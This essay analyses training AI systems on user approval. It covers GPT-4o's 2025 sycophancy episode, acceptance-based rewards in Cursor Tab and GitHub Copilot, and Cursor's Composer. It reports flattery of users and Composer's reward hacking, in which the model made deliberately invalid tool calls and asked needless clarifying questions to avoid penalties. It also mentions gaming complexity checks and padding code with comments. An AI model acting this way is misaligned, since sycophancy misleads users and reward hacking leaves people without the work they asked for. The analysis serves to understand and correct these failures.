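The best-documented case from a widely used product concerns sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

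OpenAI had made several changes at once. It tried to make better use of memory and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 2 points lower on the ratings. If the ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.4, the frank answer wins by 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training starts to favor flattering answers.

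OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations tested for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

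OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted less than a week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That explanation is incomplete, because the sycophancy became obvious within days and detecting it did not require long-term feedback. The earlier trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, but not whether answers were sycophantic. OpenAI has since said it will add evaluations for sycophancy and block a release on qualitative evidence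 even when user trials look good.

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can support the release of a worse model. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who argues that any training on thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

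The quick withdrawal also addressed only the harm that OpenAI could see. If someone left a job or sent an angry message that weekend with the model's encouragement, the consequences would not appear in OpenAI's data unless that person came back and reported them. The same limit applies to the Claude users who regretted acting on advice.

### When delay leads to divergence

Until a result arrives, it has the same effect on training as one that nobody records. The damage depends on how often the developer trains on picks in the meantime. Suppose the earlier generator, which gains from overselling, starts out overselling nothing. Each weekly update raises the share of oversold proposals by one percentage point as long as training rewards overselling. Once the developer begins to receive reports of failures and traces most of them, each update lowers the share by one point.

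| When failures arrive | Highest share of oversold proposals |
|---|---|
| After 8 weeks | 8% |
| After a year | 52% |
| Never recorded | 100% |

With a delay of eight weeks, the problem is small and corrects itself. If the delay is a year, it still corrects itself, but only after the generator has oversold many proposals. If nobody records the failures, nothing corrects it. A developer could avoid the problem at any delay by waiting for results before training, but the generator would improve very slowly.

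A long horizon alone should therefore not cause divergence. The danger arises when the outcome goes unrecorded while picks arrive quickly, if appeal comes at the expense of value. A research assistant whose developer learns only from finished projects could stay honest despite a two-year wait. A support tool could get steadily worse even though its errors harm guests within days, because its developer retrains it every week on what agents accept and never finds out which refusals were wrong.

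## Code assistants trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Code is probably the kind of proposal best suited to training on users' choices. Most people who use a code assistant can read the code they accept, they usually find out within minutes if it doesn't run, and the company behind the assistant can check later whether they kept it. If users' choices still mislead the company, they will probably mislead it more in customer support or research planning.

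### Learning when to stay silent

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Often it should suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and even a perfect model can't predict the next edit if nothing in the code indicates it.

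One way to decide when to show a suggestion is to use a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor cite a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot did this with a small model. The model calculated a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and the programmer's response to the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

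In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward makes no suggestion below that point. At $p = 0.4$, a suggestion gains 0.15 on average, and at $p = 0.1$ it loses 0.15. To set any other threshold $\tau$, a developer can use rewards of $1-\tau$ for an accepted suggestion and $-\tau$ for a rejected one.

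Over many suggestions, the total reward equals the number accepted minus a quarter of the number shown. Maximizing this total is different from maximizing the acceptance rate. Suppose Tab could make 100 suggestions that programmers accept 90% of the time and another 100 that they accept 40% of the time. If it makes only the first 100, the acceptance rate is 90% and the reward is 65. If it makes all 200, the rate falls to 65% but the reward rises to 80. A model trained only to maximize the rate would withhold the second 100, including 40 that programmers would have accepted.

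Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The company maximizes it with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ when the code is in state $s$, and $R$ is the reward, then the average reward $J$ rises fastest in the direction

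$$\nabla_\theta J = E\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The average on the right covers actions that the current model takes. After an update, the old log contains the previous model's actions, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accept about 1% more suggestions in total than before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers accepted 250 and rejected 750. The new model would make 790, of which they would accept 253 and reject 537, so the main benefit would be fewer interruptions.

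### What an acceptance rate can hide

An acceptance rate can also rise when the system withholds suggestions, including some good ones. Mozannar and colleagues tested a filter on two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, 91.3% of which the programmers had rejected. Without the filter, they accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. With it, they would have seen 47 of those 100 and accepted about 18, a rate of 38%. The paper gives 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. The rate would have risen by more than two-thirds without any suggestion getting better, and programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

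Cursor's result is better than this because the number of acceptances held steady. GitHub reports similar figures for a Copilot feature that suggests the next edit. It refined the model behind that feature by reinforcement learning, but the rewards came from a large language model with written grading criteria, and GitHub used programmers' choices to decide which version to release. The last column below is the product of the two reported changes, with both treated as relative.

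| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

A code assistant can make fewer suggestions and have a higher share of them accepted, as Cursor's does, without being trained on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. GitHub raised its acceptance rate in May by making its model suggest less often, after programmers complained that it suggested too much.

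The pattern also doesn't show that the accepted code was good. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a plausible line with a hidden bug gets a reward of 0.75 as soon as the programmer accepts it. An unfamiliar but better solution with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, so the Tab model learns not to show it, and the log then contains no evidence that anyone would have benefited from it.

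### Short suggestions and padded ones

A generator can also raise its acceptance rate by proposing less at a time. Suppose each line independently has an 80% chance of being what the programmer wants, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. A ten-line suggestion then has an 11% chance of acceptance. With Cursor's simplified reward, it loses 0.14 on average, while a one-line suggestion earns 0.55. The model would write one line at a time, and the programmer would have to make ten decisions to get ten lines.

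Mozannar and colleagues suspected that ranking by acceptance would have this effect. They trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, then used it to rank candidate suggestions for 164 Python problems with known solutions. The candidates for each problem were the correct solution and every version of it cut off partway through. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the rankings did not clearly favour any length. Once the prompt also contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked candidate in over 60 of the problems covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code. In at least 40, it was just the first token, which might be a single word such as "return".

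Every candidate was correct as far as it went, so the model preferred fragments even when a complete answer was available. However, the experiment did not train a generator on these preferences, and the predictions came from a log of Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. It added other targets, including accepted-and-retained characters, which measure how much of a suggestion stays in the code after the programmer accepts it.

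Counting characters changes the best length. In the example, a suggestion of $n$ lines now delivers $n \times 0.8^n$ accepted lines on average:

| Lines suggested | Chance of acceptance | Accepted lines on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.07 |

A code assistant that maximized accepted lines would write four or five at a time. If characters count only when they remain in the code, the assistant gets no credit for code that a programmer accepts and soon deletes.

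GitHub reports that its newer model increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. A better model can improve both measures. But the new model also responded 35% faster, and a suggestion that arrives sooner may be more useful even if its content is the same. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the change of target.

Rewards that favour length can cause the opposite problem. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning over-optimized for longer completions and filled them with comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments. GitHub says this training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the padding may not have come from programmers' choices. Still, a reward based on the number of characters retained would encourage the same padding, because comments can't stop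 a program from working and programmers may leave them in.

### Composer and its two ways out

Cursor also has a model called Composer, which carries out larger requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains it on responses from real users. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It releases the new version if it passes a set of tests, and can do this as often as every five hours.

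Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are better measures than acceptance because they reflect what happened after the programmer received the code. But the company published them without baselines or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much the differences matter.

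*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two ways Cursor measures whether its agent did a good job. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed periods of time. The other uses a language model to read the programmer's reply. If the programmer moves on to the next feature, Cursor takes this as a strong sign of success, and if they paste in an error message, as a sign of failure. After one test using these measures, Cursor dropped a more expensive model for summarizing context because it made almost no difference to the agent's quality.

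Even when trained on real users' reactions, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor initially discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen even if invalid calls were never rewarded, since each penalty for a failed attempt made similar attempts less likely and other outputs, including invalid calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these examples as failures. The company has not explained how it discovered the behavior.

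Composer's other evasion, which was harder to recognize, was to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores -1, and a question scores 0. The model then does best by asking whenever its chance of success is below 50%, even if the request is clear. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how many Composer asked. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring before the rate of edits collapsed, and changed the reward to stabilize it.

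Both behaviours resemble Tab showing no suggestion. Showing nothing is often right for Tab, so Cursor deliberately attached no penalty to it. A programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants one, so letting the model avoid the work without penalty was a mistake. It can also make an outcome signal misleading. If Composer attempts only the edits it is most likely to get right, a larger share of its edits will last even though it does less of the work. A company therefore needs to measure how many requests the model completes as well as how many of its edits last.

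Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a company trains on live use, but that it is also easier to detect, because real users have work to finish and each attempt serves as a bug report. This is persuasive for broken tool calls, which leave programmers without the help they asked for, but less so for code with a hidden fault, because programmers won't report a fault they haven't noticed.

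Rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't entirely solve this problem either. For Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs, asked the model to rebuild them, and used the programs' tests to determine the reward. The tests check whether the code works rather than whether someone likes it, but Cursor found that training on such tasks at large scale could also cause unexpected reward hacking.

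### From code to finished software

The figures from Cursor and GitHub are self-reported and measure only stages well before the finished product. Independent researchers have followed the effects of AI coding tools further, but their studies cover such tools in general, and none compares an assistant trained on accepted and rejected suggestions with one trained another way. The studies can't show what that kind of training causes, but they can show how much a measure taken close to the user's choice may differ from later results.

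Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how the two people's work changed. Together, autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent increased commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and software releases rose by only 30%.

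Autocomplete, the type of tool closest to Tab, raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI helps them write. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight at a single stage, output $Y$ would depend on the amount of code $X$ and human effort $H$ as follows:

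$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Starting from $X = H = 1$, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because reviewers would have no more time than before.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. More apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may have been poor, or good ones may take time to find users, and the data don't show which. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly.

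In the terms used for feeds, this looks more like waste than divergence, because releases rose, though much less than the amount of code. A company that judged its assistant by accepted code would greatly overestimate the assistant's contribution to finished software, but nothing in the study suggests that the assistant made programmers less productive.

### When merging becomes a weaker test

After a programmer accepts suggested code, the next human decision is often whether to merge a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

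By the end, active programmers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of those requests as AI-authored. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to adopting and continuing to use AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The share of pull requests that programmers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes also fell slightly.

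These rates are reassuring, but reviewers were looking less closely:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load had roughly doubled, and the checking rule predicts that people check less when they are busier. A merge used to show that a colleague had read the code, but now code might be merged unread. A developer could still train on merges, but they would be weaker evidence of quality.

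In the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. But total bug-fix requests per programmer rose 2.6 times, faster than requests as a whole, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old or new defects. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but warn that merge and reversal rates miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

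Review can be even lighter in open-source projects, where outsiders often contribute code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people wrote pull requests without AI, core members got the faster approval and less scrutiny.

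### Costs that arrive after the reward

Some problems with bad code appear only when someone tries to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. Further analysis suggested that these problems then slowed development.

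More code produces more warnings, but complexity rose even after the researchers accounted for the pace of development. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when its agent used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results don't measure the effect of Composer's training. Current models may also write simpler code.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-generated code is harder to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite studies that link it to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) that found no loss of maintainability when programmers took over code that others had written with AI. He, Miller and colleagues note that language models can write code with security vulnerabilities, but that controlled experiments have produced conflicting results on whether programmers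 using them write more or less secure software.

Security is a difficult case for training on accepted and rejected suggestions because insecure code can work perfectly in ordinary use. Suppose an assistant can write a database search with or without protection against malicious input. The unprotected version is shorter, and programmers accept it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the protected one. Both return the right results, so programmers keep whichever one they accepted. Acceptance then favours the unprotected version, and neither the Keep Rate nor satisfaction with the result favours the protected one.

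If an attacker finds the weakness sixty days later, Cursor could have updated Composer as many as 288 times. By then, several people may have edited the file, which makes the tracing problem harder than it was for a support reply. Jackson and colleagues report that most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. The researchers expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because programmers will judge a complete result. That feedback would still come well before most maintenance problems appear.

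A company could add early signs of these problems to the reward. Automated checks for complexity and common security flaws give immediate results, and the study of 806 projects suggests that warnings and complexity predict slower work. But a model can learn to pass the checks without improving the code. Jackson and colleagues mention splitting code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score. As at Netflix, the company would still need a slower measure, such as a review of sampled code months later, to test its early signs against.

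Users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions were therefore an unreliable training target on their own, even with skilled users and fast results. Data on how many characters users kept, how long the code persisted and what users complained about corrected some of the errors, mostly those that programmers could see soon after accepting the code. Training for maintainability or security requires evidence that takes longer to collect, and the rewards that Cursor and GitHub have described include little of it.
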